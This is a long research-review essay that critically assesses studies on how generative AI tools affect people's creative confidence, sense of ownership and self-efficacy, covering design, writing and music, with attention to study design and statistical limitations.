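If beginners accept bad suggestions because they cannot judge them, trained people should choose better. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus et al., 2025) compared 50 professional visual artists, averaging 22 years in the field, with 49 laypeople matched on education and first language. Everyone used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. In one task, they tried to reproduce a picture by describing it in up to 30 words. In the other, they started from a fixed opening phrase and tried to produce an image as different from the picture as possible. The generator returned four versions each time, and participants had 30 seconds to choose one.

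The artists did better at both tasks, by small margins. On a computed similarity scale where 1 means an identical image, their copies were 0.03 closer to the original and their departures from it were 0.02 further away. The researchers adjusted for the artists' greater experience with AI. Skill at looking at pictures seems to help people describe them to a machine.

Choosing among the four versions is closer to the dance teacher's problem, and the artists had no detectable advantage at it. The test was weak because the four versions were usually near-copies of one another, with an average similarity above 0.9. The score also measured only closeness to the original (or distance from it), so artists got no credit for picking a better-composed version. The experiment shows that expertise improves what people ask for, but not whether experts reject far more bad suggestions, as the expert in the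 invented example does.

### Confidence and trust during a writing session

Colombatto and colleagues asked people about their confidence before and after each task. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human–computer interaction conference CHI, tracked confidence during the task. Park and colleagues recruited native English speakers online who had used a chatbot in the past month, and analysed data from 302. Each had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words on a question from an American school examination, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. Participants whose essays ranked in the top tenth earned double pay.

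Before the task, people rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in completing academic English writing on their own, and how much they trusted a chatbot to support them. Before sending each further request, they had to rate their confidence in completing this essay on their own and their trust in the chatbot. Because the confidence ratings were about working alone, they left out the chatbot's contribution.

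Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points on a seven-point scale with each request, and trust rose by 0.111. People made between four and five requests on average, so each measure shifted by about half a point over a typical session. The researchers counted only shifts of two points or more as real. By that standard, self-efficacy stayed stable for 171 of the 302 people, ended lower for 83, dropped and then recovered for 33, and ended higher for 12. Trust was steadier, staying stable for 231 people and rising for 47.

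The people who lost confidence asked for direct edits ("Can you refine this and polish it up?") in a larger share of their requests than people who stayed stable. They more often asked for a draft and then for edits to it, or for one edit after another. They felt less ownership of their essays, which shared more wording and ideas with the chatbot's text. Those who recovered asked for review ("This is what I have so far. What do you think?") proportionally more often than those who lost confidence and did not regain it. Their sense of ownership fell between that of the other two groups.

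The finding about edits is firmer, since reviews made up only 105 of the 1,410 requests and the recovering group had only 33 members. Both findings compare people's requests over the whole session, so neither establishes whether the requests or the change in confidence came first. Asking for edits may wear down confidence, or people may stop trusting their own prose and then ask for edits. The researchers favour the first explanation because they think a diagnosis leaves the writer in control of the revision and a correction does not. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

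The study also had no group that wrote without AI. The paper's abstract describes the collaboration as decreasing self-efficacy, but confidence might have fallen just as far among people answering a timed exam question on their own. Colombatto and colleagues did have such a group, and its confidence fell as much as that of the people who received advice. The wording of the ratings in the essay study also changed, from academic writing in general to this particular essay, and some people may have found the question harder than they had expected.

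People in the three main groups began at about 6 out of 7 on the scale. Someone who starts at 6 can fall by two points but cannot rise by two, so even random changes would produce more "losers" than "gainers". For the same reason, trust rose mostly among people who began with little of it.

People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to have more self-confidence and lost it more slowly, which goes against the idea that trust in the machine displaces trust in oneself. Self-confidence fell by 0.115 points per request at average trust, and by about 0.077 points when trust was one point higher.

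These participants may not have been novices. Their high starting ratings suggest that most thought they could write the essay unaided, but the researchers did not test whether they could, so some of the confidence they lost may have been unwarranted. An argumentative essay is also very different from a poster, because it has fixed marking criteria and a style that chatbots produce fluently. Park and colleagues think the pattern could extend to creative work, and perhaps it does, but their experiment included no creative task.

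### The survey of 1,923 workers

A much larger study from the same year, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* (*Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, April 2026), seems to show a similar loss at work. According to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026), Middlesex University researchers surveyed 1,923 people in Canada and the United States. Six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking". Participants reported less confidence in their own independent reasoning and less ownership of their ideas.

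The association described these findings as a correlation. Relying on AI may make people doubt their reasoning, but people who already doubt their reasoning may equally rely on AI more. A third factor, such as a new job with unfamiliar tasks and tight deadlines, could also cause both. Workers who say their confidence has fallen are relying on memory, which may be influenced by the many articles about AI making people stupid.

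The size of the sample does not correct for how participants were recruited. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that they came through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, because the study aimed at people who already used these tools in their daily work. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. The "six in ten" figure therefore describes the respondents, and the figure for office workers in general could be quite different. The release from ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), the firm that the study's author runs, is more cautious than some of the headlines. It describes AI as neither harmful nor helpful in itself and says its effect depends on whether people stay mentally engaged.

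### Does low confidence feed on itself?

The cycle of doubt and reliance described earlier has a shorter form, in which self-doubt leads directly to delegation and delegation to more self-doubt. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, based on a survey of 299 science and engineering students, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) propose a related "cognitive debt cycle" in which trust leads to routine use, routine use weakens habits of thought, and weaker habits deepen the reliance. Like the survey of workers, this one cannot show the order in which these changes happen.

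The first link, from low confidence to delegation, has good support, but little of it comes from experiments that change people's confidence. The event planners who doubted themselves asked for more advice and copied more of it. *Intention offloading* (Sachdeva and Gilbert, 2024) describes a similar pattern outside AI: people's confidence in their memory predicts how much they use external reminders, regardless of how good their memory is. If that holds for creative software, capable people who underrate themselves will delegate work they could have done well. To show that doubt causes delegation, researchers would have to raise or lower people's confidence and see whether they delegate more or less. However, Choudhuri and colleagues found that the students most prone to disengage were those with more confidence in using computers, and that prior experience with generative AI gave no protection.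 The dance teacher's doubts about her designs and her confidence with chatbots could both push her towards delegating.

An experiment described by Penn State directly tested the second link, from delegation to lower confidence. It had 269 participants, according to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Professionals did writing tasks like those in their jobs. Some used no AI, some copied AI-generated text, and some wrote a draft first and then refined it with AI. Copying lowered people's confidence that they could do the work without AI. It also reduced their sense of ownership by nearly 20 per cent and the meaning they found in the work by 10 per cent. People who drafted first scored about the same as those who used no AI. The experiment is better evidence than Authorship Drift that delegation lowers confidence, because it includes people who worked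 without AI. It also suggests that asking AI for edits may do little harm when writers produce the draft themselves.

In the event-planning experiment, by contrast, advice left average self-confidence unchanged and raised it slightly among the least confident. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The Penn State experiment measured confidence in working without AI, while Colombatto and colleagues asked people how confident they had been in planning the event. Someone who had just handed in a thorough plan, half of it from the AI, could honestly answer "very". The two results are compatible if delegation makes people feel better about the finished work and worse about what they could do alone.

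For the loop to close, lower confidence after one task must also lead people to delegate more in the next, but none of these studies tested this third link. The closest evidence comes from the fourth event, where earlier advice had made no difference to people's self-confidence. Two rounds of advice may be too few to have a lasting effect, and each event was of a different kind. A novice who makes a poster every month might carry more over from one poster to the next.

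Even if all three links are real, they need not produce a downward spiral. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a one-point drop in confidence leads to enough extra delegation to lower confidence by another 0.3 points, and that each later drop is also 0.3 times the one before. The total loss then approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 points. Confidence would keep collapsing only if each drop were at least as large as the one before, and no experiment has yet measured how large these drops are.

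## Creative confidence before and after using AI

To tell whether AI lowers creative confidence, researchers need ratings from the same people before and after they use AI, and they need to know how those ratings would have changed without it. Krajcer and colleagues collected detailed ratings of this kind from a design course in 2024, but they had no group that worked without AI throughout.

### Three concepts alone, then three with ChatGPT

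The students were in the second year of a user experience design degree. The course asked them to design interactive shared spaces, such as a meeting place where citizens, developers and government could exchange information. Working alone, as homework over two weeks, each student developed three concepts without generative AI and filled in a questionnaire. Each then developed three more with ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, and filled in the questionnaire again. They handed in a written description and a sketch of every concept, along with their ChatGPT conversations.

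Before the task, the students' median confidence that they could find a creative solution was 4 out of 5. Their median confidence that they had come up with creative ideas was 4 after the unaided round and 3 after the ChatGPT round. Confidence in their design choices was also a point lower with ChatGPT. Their ratings of how far the process had stimulated creative thinking and how much they had felt "in the flow" both fell from 4 to 3, and energy fell from 3 to 2. Yet they thought ChatGPT was useful for finding ideas, and only three of the 35 disagreed.

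The loss of confidence was less widespread than the medians suggest. The paper's effect size for creative confidence, 0.61, is the test statistic, 2.30, divided by the square root of the number of people counted, so that number must be about 14. This suggests that the calculation left out everyone who gave the same answer both times. If so, about 21 of the 35 students were just as confident after using ChatGPT as after working alone, and most of the other 14 were less confident. Counting all 35 gives an effect size of 0.39, which is still medium.

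Two professional designers rated 214 concepts for originality, clarity, how well they addressed the problem and how likely they were to solve it. They did not know which ones involved ChatGPT. The median student's average score was 3.37 out of 5 without ChatGPT and 3.29 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The students rated the ChatGPT concepts as less useful, with a median of 3 compared with 4 for their unaided ones.

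The students' accounts of how they worked help explain the ratings. Thirty of the 35 asked ChatGPT for a detailed concept, mostly by typing in the design brief or their own version of its question. Eight copied ideas with little change. One noticed this only during the interview: "I think I just took that idea." Another found it tricky not to use the suggestions directly because some "were already relatively good by themselves". Sixteen reported less ownership of their ideas or less pride in them, and one of them said it felt as if a teammate had come up with the idea. Three students had trouble explaining important parts of their own concepts in the interviews.

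### How much the ChatGPT result can bear

Every student used ChatGPT second. By the fourth concept they had probably used their best ideas, and they were doing the same homework again, so some loss of energy and confidence would be unsurprising with or without a chatbot. Colombatto and colleagues saw self-confidence fall over four rounds of event planning whether or not people received AI advice. Krajcer and colleagues sensibly chose the fixed order to keep ChatGPT's ideas out of the unaided concepts, but to separate the tool's effect from the order's, they would have needed a second group that used ChatGPT first or worked unaided throughout. Confidence held steady during the first three concepts, but that doesn't rule out tiredness, which could show up later.

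Fatigue probably does not explain everything, though. Tired students might well feel less confident, but they would have no particular reason to say the ideas felt like someone else's. ChatGPT probably lowered some students' confidence, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

Dropout is also a problem. Of 96 students on the course, 63 agreed to take part and 35 handed in all the materials, which included three optional questionnaires and their ChatGPT conversations. These 35 may have been more conscientious than their classmates, or more bothered by AI, and the researchers had no data on the rest. The confidence ratings are rough too, since each came from a single statement.

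ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old and worked only in text. Eleven students complained that it repeated itself, and one noticed that "comfortable seating" kept coming up. A current model would offer more varied concepts and could draw them. That might make students more confident in the concepts, but it would also give them more reason to copy, so results with today's tools could be better or worse.

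### Revising a building with DALL-E 3 or real examples

In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared students who revised a design using AI images with students who used pictures of real buildings. They recruited the students, most of them from engineering, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the United States in spring 2024, and 36 finished the study. After an hour's introduction to architectural design, each student had 30 minutes to sketch a research laboratory for a site near the campus, without AI or pictures of other buildings. After a short break, they had another 30 minutes to revise the sketch. The researchers randomly assigned 18 students to revise with images they generated in DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, and 18 to look through precedents, as architects call examples of real building projects, in the online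 library ArchDaily.

After each half-hour, the students rated their creative self-efficacy from 1 to 5. Two statements concerned the task, such as "My responses to the task were creative." Three were general, such as "I have a good imagination." These are the averages for the general statements:

| Group | After first sketch | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent library | 3.537 | 3.741 | +0.204 |
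| DALL-E 3 | 3.796 | 3.574 | −0.222 |

A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change from the AI group's change:

−0.222 − 0.204 = −0.426 points

The researchers then divided this difference by the pooled standard deviation of the first ratings, about 0.785 points, to get −0.54 standard deviations (−0.543 in the paper, from unrounded data). The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if both had used the same tool. Practice and tiredness should affect both groups alike, so the subtraction removes their effects.

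Xiao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the fall in confidence in the DALL-E group, but by their own averages, the rise in the precedent group accounts for almost half of it. Nobody in the experiment revised a sketch without help, so the result could mean that generated images lower confidence, that looking at real buildings raises it, or both. The DALL-E group also started with higher ratings, and the two groups' final ratings were not significantly different.

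The effect on task-specific self-efficacy was not statistically significant, but the estimate was nearly as large as the one for general self-efficacy. Scores rose from 3.472 to 3.861 in the precedent group and stayed at 3.556 in the DALL-E group, a difference-in-differences of −0.389 points, or about −0.48 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.23 to 0.27 standard deviations. For general self-efficacy it runs from −1.07 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero. Both estimates are negative and imprecise, so they don't justify concluding that AI affected students' view of themselves but not their confidence in the task.

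The researchers also tested design quality and mental workload, making four outcomes in all. If AI affected none of them, and the outcomes were unrelated, at least one would still appear significant about 19 per cent of the time. A shift within half an hour in someone's belief in their own imagination is also odd, since such general beliefs are usually fairly stable. The ratings may partly reflect mood. Frustration rose more in the DALL-E group, though the difference was not quite significant, and one student told the program, "Too spiky, try again."

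### Did the novices design better with AI?

Four professors and four senior students rated all the sketches for clarity, detail and visual communication. Overall, the ratings did not differ reliably between the students with DALL-E 3 and those with the precedent library. The researchers then split the students at the midpoint of the ratings for their first sketches and called the lower half novices. Novices with DALL-E 3 earned higher ratings for their revised buildings than the other novices did. The tool made no detectable difference for the stronger half.

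Xiao and colleagues think this might mean that AI helps most where people have trouble putting an idea into visual form, but they call the finding exploratory, and it is weak. The eight judges barely agreed with one another. The consistency of their average ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.16 for the first sketches and 0.21 for the revised ones, so luck played a large part in who counted as a novice. The split also left only about nine people in each group. Many of the "experienced" students were also novices in the usual sense, since they had no formal training in architecture.

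### Experiments that reversed the order

Another way to control for the effects of tiredness and practice is to have half the participants use AI first and the other half use it second. Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, did this with 36 people who had some design experience, nearly all under 30. Each person had 25 minutes with ChatGPT and DALL-E 2, and 25 minutes without AI, to make one or two social media advertisements for a research group's new website. Their self-efficacy after working with AI was not significantly different from their self-efficacy after working without it.

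Five members of the research group, who were in effect the clients, rated the advertisements without knowing how they were made. They gave those made with AI higher marks for creativity (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7) and weirdness (4.3 against 3.5). They did not think these advertisements looked more appealing or would perform better, and in some comments they described them as "too busy".

After each session, participants also listed unusual uses for everyday objects without AI, a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The 12 people who had never used generative AI for design listed an average of 14.3 uses after the AI session and 12.5 after the other session, and their ideas covered more categories (12.3 against 10.2). The 24 with some experience of such tools showed no significant gain. Fu and colleagues suggest that the generated images exposed newcomers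 to unfamiliar ideas.

The result is encouraging because the gain appeared when people were working by themselves. But the test came minutes after the session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The researchers looked at prior AI experience only after dropping a planned comparison by design skill. With 12 people and several measures, a couple of significant results could be due to chance. These participants were also new to AI but not necessarily to design.

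*The Effect of Generative AI on Design Students' Critical Thinking* found a clearer loss of confidence in an experiment with 61 university students in southern China. Half the students first made a poster with traditional tools (Adobe software or handmade methods) and half with Midjourney and DALL-E. Two weeks later they swapped tools and made another on a comparable theme. When they used AI, their confidence in their critical thinking was lower by 0.86 standard deviations, a large drop. Experts who did not know which tools the students had used rated the AI posters much higher. Because the order varied, fatigue cannot explain the drop, so this is stronger evidence than the ChatGPT course that AI can lower a kind of confidence. However, the experiment measured confidence in critical thinking, and someone may feel that they thought less carefully about a poster without feeling any less creative.

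In *The influence of generative AI on design students' confidence and self-efficacy*, 35 undergraduates sketched logos by hand and then refined the sketches with a generative tool. Their self-efficacy and confidence did not change significantly. Since they had already put their ideas on paper, the students may have had less reason to see the result as the AI's work. This would fit the Penn State experiment, in which people who wrote a first draft kept their confidence. But the logo study had no comparison group, and with 35 people it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

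### Beginners who would not have started

People who have never made anything in a field have little confidence to lose. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, studied a ten-week university course in which teams of students with little or no experience of music production made three songs each and released them on Spotify. The students used song generators such as Suno and tools for lyrics, voices and cover art. The researchers reviewed the course work and interviewed nine of the 20 students, from three teams, after the course ended.

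Many of the nine students said AI had raised their confidence. One said they "never would have made a song" without knowing that a tool could fill the gaps in their knowledge. Another felt pushed outside their comfort zone and thought music might become a hobby. A third had expected making an album to be very hard but found that it wasn't, "with teammates and AI". Students with stronger musical backgrounds were less enthusiastic. One missed playing real instruments with the others, and another found that constantly regenerating clips was disruptive.

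This suggests that AI can get people past the first obstacle, which none of the experiments could show because they recruited people who had already agreed to design something. But it is limited evidence about confidence because the researchers did not measure confidence at the start, the 11 students who declined an interview may have felt differently, and teammates, a deadline and a public release can also build confidence.

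*MusicScaffold* (2025), a paper on AI in adolescents' music education, reports much less positive results. When students who had used tools that turn a prompt into music rated their ability to express feelings through music, 65 per cent chose "not capable" or "barely capable". The paper says their belief in their own creativity eroded, but it has no earlier rating, so these students may have felt much the same before they used the tools. The two groups also answered different questions. A beginner can be confident that they can produce a song and still doubt that it expresses anything of their own. One adolescent said the result didn't feel like "really what I wanted".

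### Larger and longer studies

Almost all of this evidence covers a single session or a few weeks. The largest study to follow design students from day to day is *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (Li, Yang and Bao, 2026). For 14 teaching days, 260 design undergraduates in China reported each evening how much they had used generative AI for their design work and how capable they felt of doing that work. They completed nearly 98 per cent of the questionnaires. The researchers compared each student's daily reports with that student's usual level, so the results do not depend on differences between heavy and light users.

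Students felt slightly more capable the day after they used AI more than usual. One standard deviation more use predicted an increase of 0.043 standard deviations in self-efficacy. Feeling more capable than usual also predicted slightly more AI use the next day, by 0.059 standard deviations. Both effects are tiny and could come from other things that vary from day to day, such as the stage of a project.

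Even so, these results bear on the idea that doubt leads people to delegate to AI, which then leads to more doubt. If design students usually followed that pattern, they would have used more AI after a day of low confidence, but they used slightly less. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether doubt after one piece of work leads to more delegation in the next, and it suggests a weak loop in which confidence and AI use raise each other.

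The study also shows how a one-time survey could mislead. Students who reported more everyday difficulties at the start, such as time pressure and academic trouble, used more AI on average and also felt less capable. A survey would link AI use to low confidence among such students, even though a student's days of heavier use came before slightly better days.

One of the daily questions, "Today, I believe I can complete my design learning tasks," does not specify whether with or without AI, so a student who always has ChatGPT open could honestly agree. Li and colleagues also did not distinguish students who compared and reworked the AI's suggestions from those who pasted them in, and they had no marks or expert ratings. The study covered fourteen teaching days, about three weeks, and learning to work with these tools may take longer. *Towards Reflective Incorporation of Generative AI in Design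 Practice and Education*, based on interviews with 11 students after 14 weeks of design activities, concludes that the ability to use AI effectively develops gradually.

The kind of help may matter more than the amount. A small study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), measured writers' self-efficacy twice under different kinds of AI help. All five people who received help with sentences lost confidence, by an average of 5.7 points. Scores hardly changed for people with no AI or with full AI help. Scores rose by an average of 11.1 points for people who received help finding ideas, but mostly because one person improved a great deal. The groups are far too small to rank the kinds of help, though the drop with sentence-level help matches what Park and colleagues found among essay writers who mostly asked for edits.

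### What the meta-analyses measure

Ren, Stephens and Lee (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Learners' Self-Efficacy*, combined 23 studies published up to February 2025 and found that AI raised learners' self-efficacy by 0.76 standard deviations. That would put the average learner with AI above about 78 per cent of those without it. Sixteen of the studies found a significant increase, two a significant decrease and five no clear effect. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, reports a larger gain of 0.91 from learning aids built on language models, across seven studies and 609 people, but rates the certainty of that figure as very low.

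These gains seem to conflict with design students losing confidence, partly because the meta-analyses mostly cover different uses of AI. Ren and colleagues included tutoring systems and educational robots, and the typical study measured whether students felt more able in a subject after an AI had helped them study it. A nursing student who has practised with an AI tutor has learned some nursing, but a design student who receives a finished concept from ChatGPT may have learned very little design. Engineering was the only discipline where Ren and colleagues found no significant effect, and they similarly suggest that direct answers may deprive students of the practical experience that builds self-efficacy.

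About 90 per cent of the variation between the 23 studies reflected real differences in their effects, not chance, so the pooled result of 0.76 is a poor guide to what any particular tool will do. Not all reviews find a gain. Deng and colleagues pooled experiments on ChatGPT alone, and according to *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, ChatGPT can improve performance without automatically making students feel more capable.

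### Is lower confidence a mistake?

Someone's confidence is accurate when it matches what they can do. If a novice overrates her designs, losing some confidence is a correction. If she rates them fairly and then loses confidence, the loss is an error. Four of the studies collected both students' ratings of themselves and judges' ratings of their work:

| Study | What students rated | With AI | What judges found |
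|---|---|---|---|
| Krajcer and colleagues | Having come up with creative ideas | Fell | No clear difference |
| Xiao and colleagues | General creative self-efficacy | Fell relative to the precedent group | No clear difference |
| Fu and colleagues (advertisements) | Self-efficacy | No clear change | More creative, no more useful |
| *The Effect of Generative AI on Design Students' Critical Thinking* | Confidence in critical thinking | Fell | Better posters |

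The judges did not find worse work with AI in any of these studies, but that doesn't mean the students who lost confidence were mistaken. The judges were scoring what the student and the program had made together, while many students seem to have been rating their own part in it. A student who pasted in ChatGPT's concept was right to feel less sure of having come up with creative ideas, however good the concept was.

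Usefulness is a better test, because students in the ChatGPT course rated the concepts and not their own contribution. They marked the ChatGPT concepts down and the experts did not. The experts scored written descriptions partly on clarity, so ChatGPT's fluent prose may have raised their scores for some ordinary ideas. The students knew their briefs well and may have noticed how generic the suggestions were. But the students also knew which concepts came from ChatGPT, while the experts did not, and people often mark down work when they know a machine produced it. The students probably rated the concepts somewhat too low but judged their own share in them about right.

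Comparing individual students would show whether the drop in confidence was a fair correction. It would be fair if confidence fell mostly among the students who copied ChatGPT's ideas and held up among those who reworked them. If the students who reworked the ideas lost just as much confidence, they were underrating themselves. Krajcer and colleagues have the conversations and ratings for this comparison, but they report results only for the group as a whole.

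Confidence can also be too high. Fu, Newman and colleagues warn that the music students may overestimate their ability, because many regarded the songs as their own achievement even where AI had played a decisive part. One student put AI's share at "70 or 80 %" of a song. The students had also skipped most of the preparation in which people usually learn a craft, so they had little basis for hearing what was wrong with the results. They made three songs with teammates and AI, so they are right to believe they can do that, but nobody tested whether they could make one without AI.

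Overestimating her ability may still help a beginner if it leads her to try again and learn from the next attempt, while an accurate but low opinion of it could harm her if it makes her give up. The dance teacher never thought she could design, so the loss that matters for her is probably the willingness to try, which the experiments with design students did not measure.

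## How comparison and credit change a person's view of their own ability

An AI poster can change what the dance teacher believes about her own ability in two ways. She may compare herself with whatever made the poster and feel more or less capable. If she helped make it, she also has to judge how much of the result is hers. A colleague who only sees the poster can make the comparison but has no share of the work to judge. The design students who worked with ChatGPT or DALL-E 3 were exposed to both influences at once, so their confidence ratings cannot be used to separate the two effects.

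### Comparing oneself with a machine

When there is no objective score, as in drawing or telling jokes, people often judge their ability by comparing themselves with others. Comparison with someone worse tends to raise their opinion of themselves, and comparison with someone better tends to lower it, but only if the other person is similar enough. In Kellogg Insight's *Knock Knock. Who's There?* (2025), marketing professor Jacob Teeny gives the example that watching his two-year-old daughter struggle with a puzzle doesn't make him feel exceptionally good at puzzles. He thinks people see generative AI as "a kind of semi-human", similar enough for the comparison to affect how they see their own ability.

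Reich and Teeny tested whether people judge their own ability differently when they believe AI made a piece of work. They ran seven main experiments with 3,604 adults recruited online between June 2024 and February 2025. Participants were British in one experiment and American in the rest. Each person saw one piece of work. The researchers told some that generative AI had made it and others that a fellow survey participant had. These labels were often false; one poem, for example, was by Robert Frost. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed they could have made something better. Since both groups saw the same work, only the label could explain a difference in their ratings.

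| Work shown | People | Confidence if told "AI" | Confidence if told "a person" | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Weak or strong caption | 802 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
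| Short story (repeat) | about 400 | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| Factual paragraph | about 400 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.01 |

The average person who believed AI had made the drawing was more confident than about 71 per cent of those who believed a person had made it. People also rated the maker's drawing ability lower when they believed it was AI, at 4.63 out of 7 compared with 5.78 for the supposed person. Labelling the joke and the first cartoon caption as the work of AI or a person changed people's confidence but not how funny they found the work, so they were probably comparing themselves with the maker and not just with the work.

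The best test of that explanation comes from an experiment in which half the participants read a story about rain and half read a factual paragraph about rain. People thought AI and human authors were about equally good at writing up facts, and the label on the factual paragraph made no difference to their confidence. If the word "AI" made people feel superior in general, it should have done so for the facts as well. The test used only one paragraph on one topic, but the result fits the explanation well.

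### How much the added confidence is worth

After the first story experiment, the researchers offered participants a chance to write a story from the same outline. Of those who thought AI had written the original, 23.5 per cent said yes, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who thought a person had. Nobody who agreed had to write one. Still, the dance teacher lacks this willingness to try, and seeing a poster she knew AI had made might encourage her to make her own.

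Thinking more highly of her own work would not make a beginner's poster any better. In a British experiment, participants each saw a caption for a cartoon and then wrote their own. Those shown a caption presented as AI-written rated their own as funnier (3.52 against 3.16), but three raters who did not know which group each writer was in saw no difference between the groups' captions.

The main results may also overstate the change in self-belief. Someone who thinks little of AI poetry could say she would write a better poem, yet think no more highly of herself. So Reich and Teeny asked about 1,600 other people how confident they were that they could come up with a short story at all. The AI label still raised confidence, but by only about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, calculated from the averages, which is less than half the effect in the two story experiments above. The experiments also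 had no group that saw no work, so work labeled as AI's may have left people's confidence unchanged while work labeled as human lowered it.

Reich and Teeny acknowledge that their set-ups were very simple and that all their participants were Western. Their evidence that a low opinion of AI causes the added confidence is mostly statistical, and they do not know how long the effect lasts. The participants also only looked at work, usually for a minute or two, whereas a beginner who asks a design program for a poster may feel partly responsible for it.

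### When the AI is far better than the novice

An AI poster can be much better than anything a novice could make, and the comparison might discourage her. In one of the experiments in the table, Reich and Teeny took a weak caption ("Back up, cat") and a much funnier one, and labelled each as written by AI or by a person. People who saw the funnier caption were 1.40 points less confident that they could beat it, while the AI label added 0.42 points whichever caption they saw. Someone who saw a funny caption from AI should therefore be about one point less confident than someone who saw a weak caption from a person. Part of this gap arises because people rated whether they could beat the caption they saw, and a funnier caption is harder to beat.

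In *Supporting Novice Creativity in Design Education Through Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Al-sa'di and Miller (2026) argue that superior AI work lowers novices' confidence, which they call a "reverse artificial confidence effect". They cite Reich and Teeny for this, although Reich and Teeny's experiments found that crediting work to AI raised confidence. Al-sa'di and Miller also ran their own experiment with 75 people aged 18 to 26 who had less than a year of formal training in interface design. Participants designed mobile app screens under three conditions in varying order: alone, with superior AI designs to look at, and with AI designs that came with explanations and adjustable controls. Before and after each task, they rated eight statements about their creative self-efficacy from 1 to 7.

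Participants' average score fell from 3.91 to 2.83 after they saw AI designs without explanations. It barely changed when they worked alone (3.87 to 3.94) and rose when the designs came with explanations (3.73 to 4.11). They also produced about half as many ideas with the unexplained designs in view as they did when working alone.

So Al-sa'di and Miller measure a fall in confidence, but they assume that AI is the cause. No condition showed equally good designs by a human designer, so the quality of the examples could account for the whole fall, as the cartoon captions suggest it might. The website also opened with the title "Preserving Novice Creativity under AI Overperformance", which told participants what the researchers expected. Al-sa'di and Miller acknowledge this problem.

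The paper's figures are also inconsistent. A fall from 3.91 to 2.83 is 1.08 points, but the paper reports 1.18. Seventy-five people in three conditions should give 225 observations, but the paper reports 150. It reports a difference of 1.35 standard deviations between the two AI conditions, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 6. Outstanding examples could plausibly discourage novices, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

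### Feeling creative with AI

Students in the ChatGPT design course lost confidence even though they thought the chatbot's concepts were worse than their own, so comparison does not explain the drop. The loss of ownership that many of them reported explains it better. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that sharing credit with the tool weakened architecture students' belief in their own creativity.

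In a December 2023 survey by Faiella and colleagues, 273 adults who had used AI tools rated 11 statements from 1 to 5, first about themselves in general and then about themselves working with AI. For example, "I trust my creative abilities" became "I trust my AI-augmented creative abilities". The average rating was 3.90 in general and 3.22 with AI, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations. Six statements were about confidence, and five were about how important creativity was to the person's sense of self. The researchers combined the two sets because people's answers to them were so closely related, so the gap could reflect lower confidence, a weaker creative identity or both.

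The lower scores with AI suggest that many people were rating their own part in the result. If they had been rating what they could produce, their scores should have been at least as high as without AI, since they could always ignore its suggestions. Some may have found the tools unhelpful, though, and the researchers leave open whether the cause was difficulty with AI or a fear that the work would no longer be authentic.

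The wording could also explain part of the gap, because a person might reject a statement about AI such as "Creativity is an important part of my cyberhuman-self" without feeling any less creative. The two questionnaires passed a test of whether they measured the same thing only after the researchers let seven of the 11 statements differ in how strongly they reflected it. Participants did not create anything during the survey, so it does not show that using AI lowered anyone's confidence. The researchers told Dolan (2025), in *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?*, that many people were still getting used to the tools in 2023.

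The most relevant finding for beginners is that people with a low opinion of their creativity in general rarely felt creative with AI either. This goes against the hope that AI gives confidence to people who lack it. But the music students who released songs made with AI were proud of having finished something, and people can be proud of that without feeling creative.

### Love, authenticity and credit

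Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 651 people about work they had really made. There were two American samples, of 201 and 200, and a British one of 250, and all the participants used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one creative work made alone and one made with AI, most often a piece of writing, art or design, and rated both from 1 to 7. These are the British averages:

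| Rating | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The work contains love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| The work reflects who the maker is | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| How creative the work is | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Quality of the work | 5.38 | 4.92 |

In all three samples, people felt clearly less authentic about the work they had made with AI. The study did not measure ownership directly. Its closest measure was a rating of whether the work reflects the maker, but a person can fully own a poster and still feel that it doesn't reflect her. The study also did not measure how capable people felt, so it shows how people feel about credit but not whether losing credit lowers their confidence.

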